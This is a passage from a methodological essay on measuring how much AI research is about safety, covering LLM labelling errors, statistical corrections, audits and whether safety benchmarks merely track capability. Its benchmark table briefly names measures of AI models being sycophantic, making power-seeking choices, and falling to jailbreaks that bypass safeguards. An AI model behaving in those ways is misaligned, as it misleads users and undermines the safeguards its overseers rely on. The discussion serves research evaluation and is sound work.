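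Liu's remedy is to run several versions of the prompt and take the majority label. With ten versions, the spread in agreement fell by 90 per cent and average accuracy rose by about 9 per cent, at ten times the cost. A two-pass design makes a vote among fewer versions affordable. At the prices implied by Silva's saving, running three versions of the long prompt on the screened papers would cost less than half as much as running one version on the whole corpus.

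A prompt tuned on one set of papers may label other papers less accurately. The Tracker revised its prompt until it classified papers fairly by the project's own criteria, so the final version needs to be tested on papers that nobody looked at while writing it.

### Abstracts written to attract a label

The safety labels in all three studies are based on titles and abstracts, so a model that judges how central safety is to a paper must rely on the authors' own description of their work.

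Silva finds that safety papers focused more on safety as the field grew. If the gap between the screened and confirmed shares really was constant, only about a quarter of the papers screened as safety passed the centrality test in 2020, compared with about four fifths in 2025. The abstracts don't show whether researchers became more serious about safety or learnt to mention it in the first sentence.

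Deleting the sentences about motive from a sample of abstracts and labelling them again can show whether changes in wording account for some of the growth in safety papers. If, for example, the label changes for 5 per cent of safety papers from 2020 and 20 per cent of those from 2025, some of the growth comes from how papers describe their motives. Labelling only the methods section would test the same thing with less need for judgement, but it costs more because the text is longer.

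### Models that change

Companies update and withdraw models, so the model used in a study may not be available a year later, even under the same name. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that small differences in settings, or even in the computing environment, can change the labels, whether the model is open or commercial. Silva used models whose weights anyone can download, so the labelling can be repeated in principle. But Silva ran them at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the output vary at random, so a second run would label some papers differently even if nothing else had changed.

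This problem will arise when the Tracker adds NeurIPS 2026. Suppose a newer model wrongly labels 2 per cent of non-safety papers as safety, up from 1 per cent with the old model. In a year with as many papers as 2025, that would add about 115 papers to a count of 744, and the chart would show a false rise of 15 per cent. Relabelling a fixed set of old papers with every new model would expose such a change. If the labels differ, the whole series needs relabelling with the new model, because combining labels from both models would leave a break in the trend.

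### Errors that two models share

Checking one model's labels against a second model's can reveal only the mistakes that the two don't share. Suppose two models each label papers as safety or not safety, and each mislabels 5 per cent of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5 per cent of papers and are both wrong on 0.25 per cent. If they are instead both wrong on 3 per cent, agreement rises to 96 per cent, although neither model is more accurate. High agreement can therefore result from shared mistakes. In a field where 3 per cent of papers are about safety, those shared mistakes could double the count if they were all false positives.

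Two models are likely to make the same errors because they are trained on much the same text and, in these studies, are given the same prompt and abstract. A paper on "safe" reinforcement learning may only be about cautious use of limited data, but both models could label it as safety research because of that word. Choosing a model from another family helps a little, but it can't help when the abstract is misleading or the prompt contains a mistake.

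Silva acknowledges that the validation doesn't cover papers on which both models agree and are both wrong. To find them, two people who can't see the models' labels have to read a random sample of the agreed papers, including those that both models rejected. Roytburg and Miller came closer to this by having two people review undisputed decisions, but only for papers that had already matched a keyword. Reading a sample of 300 would take a few days, and nearly all the rejected papers in it would be unrelated to safety.

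## Correcting a measured share and comparing it with others

An analyst who knows a classifier's recall and false positive rate can work back from the measured share to the true one. Let p be the true share, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The classifier labels a fraction r of the safety papers and a fraction f of all the others, so

measured share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving this for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

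true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the earlier example, the classifier labelled 7.8 per cent of the 1,000 papers as safety, with a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 4 per cent. The correction gives (7.8 − 4) / (80 − 4), which is 5 per cent, the true share.

The formula uses recall and the false positive rate because, unlike precision, they don't automatically change when safety papers become more common. In principle, one measurement of each could be used to correct every year of a series. But the corrected share is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the true rate in the example were 5 per cent, the corrected share would be 3.7 per cent, and if it were 3 per cent, the corrected share would be 6.2 per cent. An error of 10 percentage points in recall would change the corrected share by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage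 points.

### Why Georgetown's test scores can't correct its share

ETO doesn't publish its safety classifier's false positive rate, but the published scores imply one. They fit a test set in which about 309 of every 1,000 articles were about safety. The classifier found 247 of these, missed 62, and wrongly labelled 91 of the other 691. Its false positive rate was therefore about 13 per cent. Applying the correction to the published share of 2 per cent gives

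(2 − 13.1) / (79.8 − 13.1) ≈ −17%

which is impossible. Using the inferred share of 3 per cent for 2019–2024 gives −15 per cent.

Applying the same test results in another way gives an equally bad estimate. In the test, 73.1 per cent of the articles labelled safety were about safety, as were 9.4 per cent of those not labelled safety (62 of 663). If both figures held for the whole corpus, where 2 per cent of articles are labelled safety, the true share would be 0.02 × 73.1 + 0.98 × 9.4, or about 11 per cent, compared with −17 per cent from the first method.

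The arithmetic is correct, but the error rates come from a different set of articles. With a false positive rate of 13 per cent, the classifier would label at least 13 per cent of AI articles as safety even if none of them were. It labels only 2 or 3 per cent, so its false positive rate in the corpus can't be above 3 per cent.

The test was harder because ETO's staff had selected articles that might be related to safety. Even the articles that weren't about safety were often close to the topic, such as a paper on making image recognition work in fog, while most AI articles are much easier to reject. This selection made sense because a random sample of 2,806 AI articles would have contained perhaps 80 about safety, too few to train or test a classifier well. But it means that the classifier's error rates on this test set can't be used to correct a measured share.

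The correction also requires measuring how common near misses are, because a wrong guess can change the result substantially. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 13 per cent of near misses and 0.1 per cent of other non-safety articles, and its recall is the same as in the test. A measured share of 2 per cent then corresponds to a true share of 1.6 per cent if near misses make up 5 per cent of non-safety articles, but only 0.8 per cent if they make up 10 per cent.

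Roytburg and Miller's keyword test has a similar problem. Their safety list wrongly matched 41 per cent of the non-safety papers in the test. At that rate, it should have matched at least 41 per cent of their corpus, but only 11.6 per cent of the 102,329 papers matched either the safety list or the ethics list. One likely reason is that the test counted a safety-list match on any of its 75 ethics papers as an error. Ethics papers share many words with safety papers and are far rarer in the corpus than in the test.

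### Auditing a random sample

The remedy is to have people read papers drawn at random from the corpus itself, some that the classifier labelled safety and some that it didn't. The first group shows the precision. The second shows the false omission rate, which is the fraction of papers not labelled safety that really are about safety. The true share is then

labelled share × precision + unlabelled share × false omission rate

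Suppose the classifier labels 2 per cent of papers as safety, with a precision of 70 per cent. The correctly labelled papers then make up 1.4 per cent of the corpus, and the true share depends on how many safety papers are among the other 98 per cent:

| False omission rate | Missed papers, as a share of the corpus | True share | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 74% |
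| 1% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 59% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 42% |

Going from one missed paper in 200 to one in 100 adds half a percentage point to the share. An audit therefore has to measure a very small rate precisely, which takes a large sample. For a rate q and a margin of error d, at 95 per cent confidence, the number of papers to read is

n = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / d²

If 0.5 per cent of unlabelled papers are safety papers, measuring that rate to within 0.2 points takes a sample of about 4,800, of which only about 24 would be safety papers. A sample of 320 labelled papers is enough to measure the precision to within 5 points. Because labelled papers are only 2 per cent of the corpus, this error contributes 0.1 points of uncertainty to the share. The two samples together give a share of 1.9 per cent, plus or minus 0.22 points. Without a classifier, people would have to read about 14,700 papers drawn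 at random to get the same margin.

Reading 4,800 abstracts at two minutes each would take one person about four working weeks. Smaller audits leave much more uncertainty, even when they find no errors. If someone reads 300 unlabelled papers and finds no safety papers, the false omission rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (as a rule of thumb, finding none in n papers rules out rates above about 3/n). In the example, the true share could then be between 1.4 and 2.4 per cent.

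Reading a larger share of the doubtful papers than of the rest reduces the total number that must be read for a given margin of error. Suppose 8 per cent of the corpus contains a safety keyword but has no safety label, and 5 per cent of those papers are about safety. Another 90 per cent has neither a keyword nor a label, and only 0.1 per cent of those papers are about safety. Reading 800 papers from the first group and 1,300 from the second gives about the same margin as reading 4,800 drawn at random from the two groups combined. However, the 1,300 papers should contain only one or two about safety, so the result could depend on a single paper and the usual formula for the margin is unreliable.

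The readers' own mistakes can also distort the estimated false omission rate. If they wrongly call one unrelated paper in 200 a safety paper, they will report a rate of 0.5 per cent even when the classifier has missed nothing. A second person should therefore check every unlabelled paper that the first reader calls a safety paper, which takes little time because there are so few. The second person should also read some of the papers the first reader rejected, in case the first reader is too strict.

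Measuring growth requires a separate audit of each year being compared. A single audit spread over all years would give only the average error, not whether the classifier had become worse at recognising new work. With two audits of the size above, the margin of error on the change between two years is about 0.3 points. For small collections, it is easier to read everything. For example, the three conferences in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the study behind the AI Safety Research Tracker, accepted only 3,669 papers in 2020.

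ETO's documentation describes no audit of this kind, but outsiders could carry one out using the public labels in ETO's overlay for OpenAlex. They would draw the unlabelled sample from works that are marked as AI and have "false" in the safety field. Until someone does this, we can only guess at the precision in the whole corpus and the false omission rate, so any estimate of the true share is a rough range. If the precision is between 50 and 73 per cent and the false omission rate is below 2 per cent, a measured share of 3 per cent means a true share of 1.5 to 4.1 per cent by ETO's own definition.

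### Combining the audit with the labels

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, is a more general form of the same idea. It takes the average of the model's labels over the whole corpus, then adds the average of the human label minus the model's label in a random sample.

Suppose a model labels 2 per cent of a corpus as safety, and people read 5,000 papers drawn at random from it. They find 30 papers that the model wrongly labelled safety and 25 safety papers that it missed. The correction is (25 − 30) / 5,000, or −0.1 points, so the estimated share is 1.9 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.29 points. The readers label 95 of the 5,000 papers as safety, so their labels alone would also give 1.9 per cent, but with a margin of 0.38 points. The corrected estimate has the smaller margin because the model's labels differ from the readers' on only 55 papers,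 fewer than the 95 that are about safety.

A less accurate model widens the margin of error, but the estimate has no systematic error as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random. Researchers don't need to understand why the model makes mistakes, because the same correction works whether it mislabels documents that contain the word "safe" or misses those that use new vocabulary. The method works for averages, differences between groups and the slopes of regression lines.

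Design-based supervised learning, a related method for social scientists, is useful when people read some kinds of paper more heavily than others. The researcher records each paper's chance of being chosen for reading and gives every paper a corrected label. With 1 for safety and 0 for anything else, a paper that nobody read keeps the model's label. For a paper that someone read, the corrected label is

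model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of being chosen

Say the model gives a paper a 0, but a reader decides that it is about safety. If the paper's chance of being chosen for reading was 1 in 100, its corrected label is 100, because it stands for about 100 similar papers that nobody read. Corrected labels are useless for judging single papers, but their average is right. They can also replace the raw labels in a regression.

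Neither method helps with a vague definition, since both treat the human label as the truth.

### Why Georgetown finds 2 per cent and the conferences find a steep rise

Newspapers quote Georgetown's estimate that safety is 2 per cent of AI research, while studies of conference papers find that safety's share has risen more than tenfold. These findings can both be true because they cover different years and use different definitions and collections of papers.

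Georgetown's headline figure pools six years, which explains part of the contrast. The Tracker's yearly share rose from 0.3 to 4.2 per cent between 2019 and 2024, but pooling those years gives 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9 per cent.

Safety's yearly share of AI research, as measured by Georgetown, is also rising in the newest data. Nine countries appear both in the country table on the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page and in its table for all AI research. In all nine, the number of safety articles grew faster than the number of AI articles between 2019 and 2024. Safety's share of AI articles rose by 23 per cent in the United States and roughly doubled in China.

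If each count grew at a steady rate, safety's share of AI articles in China, India and the United States combined rose from about 2.0 to 2.7 per cent, counting an article twice if it has authors in two of the countries. The combined share rose more slowly than China's or India's because AI research as a whole grew fastest in those two countries, where safety's share is lower than in the United States.

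This is still a rise of only about 40 per cent, compared with a twelvefold rise in the Tracker over the same years. Pooling explains why Georgetown's figure seems flat, but it doesn't explain the difference in growth.

One explanation is that a broad definition reduces the measured growth. Under Silva's narrow definition, safety's share rises from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. ETO also counts work on unwanted bias, which Silva puts under ethics, and fairness made up about 40 per cent of ethics papers throughout those years. Adding the fairness papers to Silva's safety papers gives a share of about 2.3 per cent in 2020 and 8.8 per cent in 2025. The rise is then fourfold instead of thirteenfold, because the broader category was already well established in 2020. Adding reliability research would probably reduce the growth further, but Silva doesn't give yearly counts for that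 class.

| Measure | First year | Last year | Growth | All years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, 2019–2024 | 0.3% | 4.2% | 12-fold | 1.9% |
| Silva, 2020–2025 | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13-fold | 3.1% |
| Silva with fairness added, 2020–2025 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 4-fold | 5.7% |
| ETO for China, India and the US, 2019–2024 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 1.4-fold | 2.3% |

The choice of collection probably explains much of the remaining difference. Silva found 900 safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2024. ETO counted about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, so even if all 900 are included, they make up less than 2 per cent of that total. The ten conferences supply roughly 3 per cent of ETO's AI articles, so a 3.5-point rise in safety's share at those conferences, as happened between 2020 and 2024, would raise the share for all AI research by only about 0.1 percentage points.

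Most of the other articles come from different kinds of research. The Emerging Technology Observatory finds that roughly a tenth of English-language AI articles have a medical application, and that State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, published 1,834 AI articles in six years, more than Baidu, Meta or Nvidia. Research on controlling language models could become a major topic at the leading conferences while barely affecting this total.

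### What the comparison between two conference studies can show

In principle, comparing two studies of the same conferences isolates the effect of how each defines safety research. Silva attempted this by matching, by title, 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's 5,446 papers from the conferences that both studies cover. Silva attributes the poor match on safety papers to Roytburg and Miller's broader definition.

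The definition can explain why 31 per cent of their safety papers went into Silva's reliability class, but another 32 per cent went into general machine learning. Silva says these papers use safety vocabulary in a different sense, for example in conservative reinforcement learning. A paper that only shares the vocabulary wouldn't be a safety paper even under a broad definition, so many of these cases look more like labelling errors in one study or the other.

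The disagreement also depends on the conference, and is greatest at the large machine-learning conferences, where most safety papers appear. Silva put 97 per cent of the matched papers at FAccT, an ethics conference, in either the ethics or the safety class, compared with 37 per cent at NeurIPS.

The comparison also starts only from papers that Roytburg and Miller selected, so it can't show which safety papers they left out. Silva's first pass classed 3,172 papers as safety, and the published percentages imply that only about 680 of these are among the matched papers. Some of the remaining papers, about 2,500, come from NeurIPS and ICML in 2025, which Roytburg and Miller didn't have, and others may have failed to match by title. These two reasons probably don't account for all of them. Roytburg and Miller's keyword filter may have removed many before they reached the model.

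Roytburg and Miller's written definition is broader than Silva's, but the papers they label as safety research don't include all of Silva's. The overall shares are still close, at 2.8 per cent for Roytburg and Miller (counting only papers that matched no ethics keywords) and 3.1 per cent for Silva. Two studies can report nearly the same share even when most of the papers they count are different.

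### Applying one label to both collections

The published figures can't separate the effect of the label from that of the collection, because each label has been used on only one of them. The missing measurements are these:

| | ETO's label | A conference study's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All AI articles | About 3%, all years together | Not measured |
| Papers at leading conferences | Not measured | Up from 0.3% to 4.2% |

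ETO's label is easier to extend. A researcher would look up the Tracker's 55,794 papers by title in OpenAlex, take each paper's safety label from the ETO overlay, and calculate the safety share for each year. Title matching will miss some papers, so the researcher should also recalculate the Tracker's own share using only the matched papers. Papers that ETO's AI classifier rejected have no safety label and need a separate count. If many safety papers are among them, the AI classifier explains part of the difference between the two shares.

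If the share at the conferences also rises roughly twelvefold under ETO's label, the choice of collection explains the difference. If it rises only from, say, 5 to 7 per cent, the label explains most of the difference. The arithmetic on fairness papers suggests a result between these two.

This step would also show whether ETO's classifier has become outdated. For each year, the researcher can calculate the fraction of the Tracker's safety papers that ETO also labels as safety. ETO's definition is broader, so it should cover most of them. If the fraction fell from 80 per cent in 2020 to 50 per cent in 2024, the likely reason would be new vocabulary that ETO's rules don't recognise. People should read the missed papers to check.

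To make the other missing measurement, the researcher would run the Tracker's published prompt on AI articles drawn at random from OpenAlex. If about 1 per cent of them are about safety by its narrow definition, estimating that share to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 articles a year. Six years would take 57,000 articles, close to the number that the *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* team has already labelled. Each combination would still need an audit, since a prompt written for conference papers may do badly on medical ones.

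### Questions to ask about a published share

1. What is the share in each year, and not just for all years together?
2. Does the definition include fairness, robustness and explainability, and what would the share be without them?
3. What is the total that the share is a fraction of? Five per cent of NeurIPS papers and 5 per cent of all AI articles are very different amounts of research.
4. Did anyone check the labels on papers drawn at random from that same total? Scores from a specially assembled test set show how well a classifier handles that set.
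5. How many papers without a safety label did people read, and how many of those turned out to be about safety? If the answer to the first part is none, nobody knows how much the count misses.
6. If the share has grown, did the people measuring it use the same label and the same sources throughout, and check for errors in both the early and the late years?
7. Is it a share of papers or of something else? ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations on average, against 16 for all AI articles. Safety's 2 per cent of articles therefore received about 3.5 per cent of the citations.
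8. Can outsiders see which papers were counted? With a list, they can run their own audit and test another definition.

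## Testing whether the label separates safety from capability

The labels record what papers are about, but a funder who cares about the balance between safety and capability wants to know what effect the papers have, and in particular whether they make AI systems safer than those systems would otherwise have become. The safety share may not answer that question, even if two labellers agree on every paper and an audit corrects the count.

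### Judging research by its effect on the balance

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed judging safety research by its effect on the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy and reasoning on typical tasks. They argued that a more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes but can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Research that improves a safety score by making the model smarter therefore has an unclear effect on overall risk.

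They call such side effects capabilities externalities. They think a method clearly makes AI safer only if it raises a safety metric without changing capability. For every method, they ask researchers to report the change in both the safety metric and a standard measure of capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet or the score in Atari games.

The comparison also needs a baseline, because many safety metrics improve with capability even when nobody works on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate image models tend to be better at it. Suppose each extra point of accuracy normally comes with half a point of detection. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy should then add 2 points of detection. If it adds 5, it has improved detection by 3 points beyond the trend,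 and if it adds only 2, it has contributed nothing extra. A label based on topic would count a paper on the method as safety research in either case.

Separate numbers for safety and capability are more useful than the safety–capabilities ratio that Hendrycks and Mazeika also discuss, because the ratio is infinite for a method that leaves capability unchanged. Only papers that test a method on a model have these numbers. A theoretical paper, or a study of how a model represents ideas, may have neither.

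### Which safety benchmarks rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether the metrics that safety researchers use measure anything distinct from capability. (Hendrycks was one of them.) Their title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put all the scores on a common scale.
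2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This sum is a model's capability score, and it captured 71 per cent of the variation. The small model Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.6, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.9.
3. They ran the same models on safety benchmarks, with every score arranged so that higher meant safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares how two scores rank the models. It is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical and −100 per cent if one reverses the other.

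The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40 per cent low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used to study oversight of stronger AI | 88.8% |
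| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Inferences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used to study oversight | 77.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Social bias when the text gives the answer | 76.8% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with misleading changes to the text | 65.5% |
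| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same kind of test with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated strings that bypass safeguards | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts people wrote to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
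| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resisting prompts that another model wrote to bypass safeguards | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemical | Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cyber | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |
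| WMDP, biological | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were mostly similar, at 79.8 per cent for MT-Bench and 83.1 per cent for TruthfulQA.

Results differed within topics that a codebook would treat as a single category. In adversarial robustness, language models' resistance to older text attacks correlated strongly with capability, while their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) correlated negatively. In image models, accuracy correlated at 97.9 per cent with performance on naturally confusing photographs but at −41.8 per cent with resistance to deliberately altered ones. For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the result depended on the measure. In language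 models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent, and root-mean-square calibration error at only 20.1 per cent.

The figures for WMDP are large and negative because it consists of questions whose answers could help someone build a weapon, and a wrong answer counts as safe. Stronger models answer more of the questions correctly, so they score as less safe. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make a similar point that people might judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because it could help to design a weapon. WMDP's safety score is closely tied to capability, but nobody can improve it just by training a bigger model, so Ren and colleagues don't consider the benchmark prone to safetywashing.

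The 40 per cent cut-off can't reliably separate benchmarks whose correlations are close to it. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0 to 70 per cent, and the real uncertainty is greater because models from the same family resemble one another. Discrim-Eval, at 33 per cent, and AdvGLUE++, at 46 per cent, fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, but the data can't show that their true correlations differ.

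### From a benchmark to a paper

The study compares models, whereas a paper usually tests a method, so the study's results don't show that a paper which improves TruthfulQA scores is capability research with a safety label. If a technique raised every model's TruthfulQA score by 10 points and left capability unchanged, the models would stay in the same order. The correlation with capability would be as high as before, even though the technique improved only safety.

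Ren and colleagues give an example of this. The Brier score works well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but it mostly measures accuracy when people use it to compare different models. They doubt that researchers will keep to the first use, since earlier work on robustness moved away from metrics that controlled for capability. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but not to relabel a paper that compares methods on a single model.

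The cause of the correlations is also unclear. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study by some of its authors, pointed out that newer models tend to have had more safety training as well as more capability, so a correlation might reflect the industry's history and be little evidence about the benchmark. The reader added that anyone could lower a correlation by choosing models with more safety training. Adamk agreed that the figures do not show an intrinsic or causal link, but defended them as a first guide to which safety problems will persist as models grow.

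Two studies from 2026 support part of the original finding but suggest that its individual coefficients are fragile. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Safety benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The pattern held in models from before and after October 2024.

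They also devised a relabelling test for single benchmarks. It takes a benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks in another category, ignoring signs, and subtracts its average correlation with benchmarks in its own category. For the accuracy score on BBQ, the correlation was 15 percentage points higher with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The text doesn't give the answer, so a model might choose "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, passed the test easily, with correlations 52 to 62 points higher in its own category than in any capability category tested.

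Desai and colleagues found that a shared score format predicted similar rankings between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Format may therefore have inflated some of the contrast in the table above, because most of the 12 capability benchmarks are multiple-choice, as are TruthfulQA, GPQA and QuALITY in the versions used, while the jailbreak tests grade free answers. Format can't be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also use free answers and still track capability.

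In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. A score that counts correct answers on both safe and unsafe records had a 71 per cent correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the score counted only correct answers on safe records, the correlation was 85 per cent across the first nine models but fell to 16 per cent as the team added models, to a total of 20. The correlation between two safety benchmarks went from −64 per cent with seven models to 2 per cent with 18.

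Researchers can therefore use these coefficients to pick out topics that need a closer look, but they are too unstable to use for labelling individual papers.

### Human feedback in research and products

Training from human feedback is the best-known example of safety research that made AI more useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train a system on goals that are hard to write down. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to earn a high score from that program.

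"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on simulated robots and Atari games. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions, yet it learned most of the tasks without access to the true score. It also learned new behaviour, such as a backflip, with about an hour of a person's time.

A labeller could defend either label for this paper. According to the abstract, the method requires little enough human effort for oversight to be practical, which suggests a safety label. The introduction also cites concerns about systems whose objectives differ from human values, though the word "misalignment" does not appear in the title or abstract. The results, however, are scores on standard tasks, including the Atari rewards that Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest as a measure of capability.

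OpenAI then applied the idea to language models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano says that a team there finished its first such project in 2019, and that a follow-up looked ready for use in products. He defends the work as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could study harder problems, and thinks others would have developed it anyway. He guesses that all his work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

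One critic in the comments on Christiano's post put the effect far higher, estimating that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that human feedback accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano replied that ordinary training on good example conversations would have produced a very similar effect. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had hastened advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic thought it was closer to eight to sixteen.

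The two mostly agreed on what OpenAI had done. Their estimates differ mainly because they disagree about what would have happened without it, which can't be determined from the 2017 paper.

### Capability research that served safety

The opposite case, in which capability research also improves safety, is at least as hard to label. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before learning a specific task, makes models more accurate and easier to adapt. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that it also improves robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, as does self-supervised learning, which lets a model learn from unlabelled data. They cite two 2019 papers, which they both co-authored, that demonstrated these benefits.

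A labeller would probably put those two papers under safety and the papers that developed the techniques under capability. The capability papers may have done more to make models robust, but they contributed much less to the balance between safety and capability, because capability rose too. A funder has to decide which of these to measure. Someone who wants fewer accidents from current systems might reasonably prefer to measure robustness, and someone worried about misuse of very capable systems would prefer to measure the balance.

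### What people disagree about

Ren and colleagues would keep a yes-or-no label. They define AI safety research as a set of goals that can be measured separately from general capability, so safety properties that improve with scale can be left to capability researchers. In a codebook, this becomes a rule excluding generic gains, much like the one ETO already has. The rule is practical to apply to a million papers, but it works on whole topics, and a topic such as human feedback contains very different papers. Christiano says that improving human feedback isn't automatically alignment research, but he would include work on getting correct answers from models in areas where people can't easily check the answers.

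Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements can distinguish between such papers. But they only describe a method in the laboratory, and a method with no effect on a benchmark may make a product much easier to sell. Including that effect requires estimating what happened downstream, which is closest to what a funder cares about. In the ChatGPT argument, however, two well-informed people reached very different estimates for one of the most studied cases in the field, so estimates for an ordinary paper would be close to worthless.

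Others doubt that individual papers can be sorted into safety and capability. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mix of both. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes tests for dangerous capabilities as partly an area of mutual interest, and warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, feared that research on forecasting new capabilities might advance dual-use capabilities enough to cancel its safety benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika also lend this view some support. They argue that safety depends on many indirect causes, including an organisation's culture and the cost of safety features, so it is a mistake to require that each piece of work be directly linked to a failure it prevents.

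*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) avoids the problem by defining AI safety projects as those that aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The 2017 paper could then be safety research regardless of how much it contributed to ChatGPT, just as research on a cancer drug is still cancer research if the drug fails. This is a sensible way to count activity, and most published safety shares are closer to counts of activity than to measures of effect. But under this definition, a rising share can't by itself show that the balance has shifted toward safety.

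The most workable compromise is to keep the easily applied label for the full collection and measure capability effects on a sample. The sample can show how much of the labelled safety research also advances capability, even if the classification of any one paper remains uncertain.

### Scoring papers on two axes

Draw 200 papers at random from those labelled safety, and have at least three people score each one from 0 to 3 on two questions:

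- If the result holds, how much would it reduce harm from a system of a given ability?
- How much more would it let AI systems do, or how much more cheaply?

Some raters should be capability researchers, who are more likely to notice that a technique would speed up training. Raters shouldn't see authors' names or employers, because Ren and colleagues observe that work by safety teams is often counted as safety research by association. Removing sentences about motive and varying which question comes first also help.

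Averaging several raters reduces the noise. If the scores of any two raters correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between two raters is 0.5, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.83. Studies should report reliability separately for the safety and capability questions. If raters agree about safety but not about capability, abstracts probably don't contain enough information to judge capability. For papers with experiments, the ratings can be checked against the measured gains in safety and capability.

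Suppose 110 of the 200 papers score high on safety and low on capability, 60 score high on both, and 30 score low on safety. A published safety share of 5 per cent would then consist of 2.75 percentage points of mainly safety research, 1.5 points of dual-purpose research and 0.75 points that may not be safety research. All three figures are worth publishing.

### Tracing citations

Later citations show who found a paper useful, which its abstract can't show. Raw citation counts are misleading, though, because capability papers are much more common than safety papers. Suppose a field has six capability papers for every safety paper, and one paper has 180 citations from capability research and 90 from safety research. Two thirds of its citations come from capability research, but a safety paper is three times as likely to cite it as a capability paper is. By this second measure it belongs to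 safety research, even though it was used mostly in capability research.

Someone also has to read a sample of the citing passages, since a citation may be only background. Two papers describe the 2017 method in detail, but in these passages they treat it as a training technique and don't discuss misalignment. *B-Pref* (2021) presents it as a way to bring human preferences into reinforcement learning, then gives its equations. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) treats it as one of several kinds of guidance and notes how much human effort it saves.

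This test can be circular. If the classifier labels every paper on human feedback as safety, most citations of the 2017 paper will count as safety citations, and the test will seem to confirm the classifier's label for that paper. Hand-labelling a few hundred citing papers with the two-axis questions avoids this. Citations also take years to accumulate, and they don't measure use in products, which was probably the largest effect of human feedback.

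### Recomputing without dual-purpose topics

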